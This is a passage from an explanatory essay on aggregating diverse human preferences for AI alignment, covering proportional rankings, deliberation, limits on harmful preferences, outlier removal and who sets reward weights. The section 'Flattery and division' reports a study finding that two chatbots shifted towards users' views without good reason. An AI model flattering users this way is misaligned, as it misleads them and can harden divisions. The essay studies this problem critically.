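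Pairwise proportionality can fail whenever the number of rankings, k, is at least 2 and there are at least k + 2 people. The published counterexample for four people and two rankings uses 24 options, and an exhaustive search of that case found no failures with seven options or fewer. Failures may therefore be rare in practice, though nobody has proved this. If we only require half as many of the k rankings to respect each preference, any ranking and its exact reverse meet the requirement, but this is the same uninformative pair as before.

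All three kinds are possible together when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point in either direction. The gaits have this structure when ordered by speed. Preferences are *single-crossing* when the people can be placed on a line so that the preference between any two options changes at most once along it. In that case, pairwise and solid-coalition proportionality are possible together, using only rankings that some people already hold.

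Without such structure, choosing a few representative teachers and copying their rankings may not work. Halpern and colleagues give an example with four people and six options in which no two of the original rankings satisfy any of the three requirements. New rankings can do better, but a reward model may not be able to learn them. Real teachers rarely provide complete rankings, and it is an open question whether the guarantees hold for partial ones.

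### Agreement by discussion

A developer can ask people to work out an answer together instead of applying a formula to their existing preferences. Discussion can uncover options that nobody had included in the comparisons. If group B wants a slow robot because the fast one is noisy, a quieter fast gait might satisfy everyone. People can also explain how much is at stake for them, something that comparisons measure badly.

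AI can help with this. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues mention systems that draft consensus statements and mediators such as the Habermas Machine. Developers have also experimented with public participation. Alamdari and colleagues cite OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme and Meta's citizens' assembly on AI governance as examples.

Discussion takes time, so it works better for setting general rules than for judging millions of individual answers. Confident speakers may dominate, and agreement can come from pressure to conform. Some conflicts will remain unresolved however long people talk. The participants then need a fallback rule, and whoever would win under it has less reason to compromise. If the fallback is the weighted mean, group A can refuse to negotiate and get the fast gait.

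### Preferences that should not count

All these methods aim to represent what people want, but some people want things that a system shouldn't provide. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's preferences would determine style, conventions and the many value trade-offs that respect those limits. A local custom of paying bribes, for example, would not justify a chatbot helping to arrange one.

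Part of their objection is that some preferences rest on mistakes. They cite evidence that the median person in rich countries underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and that people reward answers that agree with their own beliefs. A set of reward functions shouldn't represent such a false belief in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Separating factual errors from conflicting preferences before aggregating would deal with this part of the objection, at least where the facts are clear.

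The harder cases are carefully considered preferences that harm others. Limits on which preferences count are probably unavoidable here, but somebody has to draw them. Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that their own limits are culturally laden. The limits can also conflict. For example, European law can require a system to leave out information about a person, which would be misleading under their definition of honesty. They would have the system comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows.

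Others want the affected people to negotiate the limits. Kazeev and Phan reply that people with harmful values may agree to endorse those values. But if the developer sets the limits alone, people who disagree with those limits have no say. Publishing the limits separately from the preference data at least lets outsiders see which views the developer excluded and which were outweighed by other preferences.

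Removing unusual reward functions is a poor substitute for such limits. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that a developer can drop extreme outliers from a calibrated set without losing much accuracy, where an outlier is a reward function that disagrees with the population far more than the best single one would. But dropping outliers could remove harmless views that are unusual and keep harmful ones that are popular. The theorem is also of little use when annotators often disagree. On MultiPref, even the best single reward function would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than twice as often, or over 74% of the time. A function that always sided with the minority would disagree only 63% of the time, so no reward function could count as an outlier.

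### Flattery and division

Personal policies raise the opposite worry, that a system will adapt to people too much. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a chatbot can express a wide range of views across the population while telling each user only what that user already believes. Over time, this could harden people's views and push groups apart.

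Their evidence is a small test of two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both tended to move towards the user's view, and when they changed position they seldom did so for good reasons. Newer models may behave differently. Neither tested model was trained separately for each user, so the test doesn't show that personal reward models make flattery worse, and a developer can't avoid flattery just by pooling.

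Vishwarupe and colleagues want a chatbot to mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out reasonable disagreement, and change its position only when given a reason. A developer could apply that standard to every policy and personalise the rest, such as length, tone and level of detail. The distinction isn't always clear, because choosing which details to include can also favour one side. Offering only a small menu of policies is another safeguard, since each one has to suit many people. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep their calibrated sets small.

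A model can adapt to a user without flattering them. A user who asks for shorter answers or vegetarian recipes should get them, because a compromise with other people's preferences would serve that user worse without helping anyone else. The case against adapting is strongest on questions of fact, and on political or moral questions where the user would benefit from knowing that others disagree.

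### Who sets the weights

Under any rule for a shared policy, someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much. Weighting everyone equally seems natural, though giving more weight to the people a decision affects most might be fairer. For example, pedestrians have more at stake than shareholders in how a delivery robot walks. The developer also has to define the population. Wu and Bodhwani show that a claim to represent people is incomplete until it specifies which people, because a country, an age group and all users can have quite different preferences.

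The max-min result depends less on the sizes of the groups than on how the developer divides people into them. If the developer splits group B by age, and the older members want an even slower robot, that subgroup may become the worst-served and decide the policy. Anyone who can define a new group can change the result, and no formula can determine which divisions between people matter.

Developers have a lot of power over the resulting behaviour whether they pool preferences or keep the rewards separate. A pooled reward model weights people by how many comparisons they supplied, which is hard to defend as a principle. With separate rewards, a developer can publish the weights, the scale and the rule, and calculate how the policy would change under other choices. In the gait example, this calculation would show that group B gets either everything or nothing depending on the units, which is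 a good reason not to rely on the weighted mean there.

Disclosing the rule gives people more opportunity to misreport their preferences and to object to the rule. A public body or an elected panel could set the weights instead of the developer, though its members would still have to choose a rule for settling their own disagreements.
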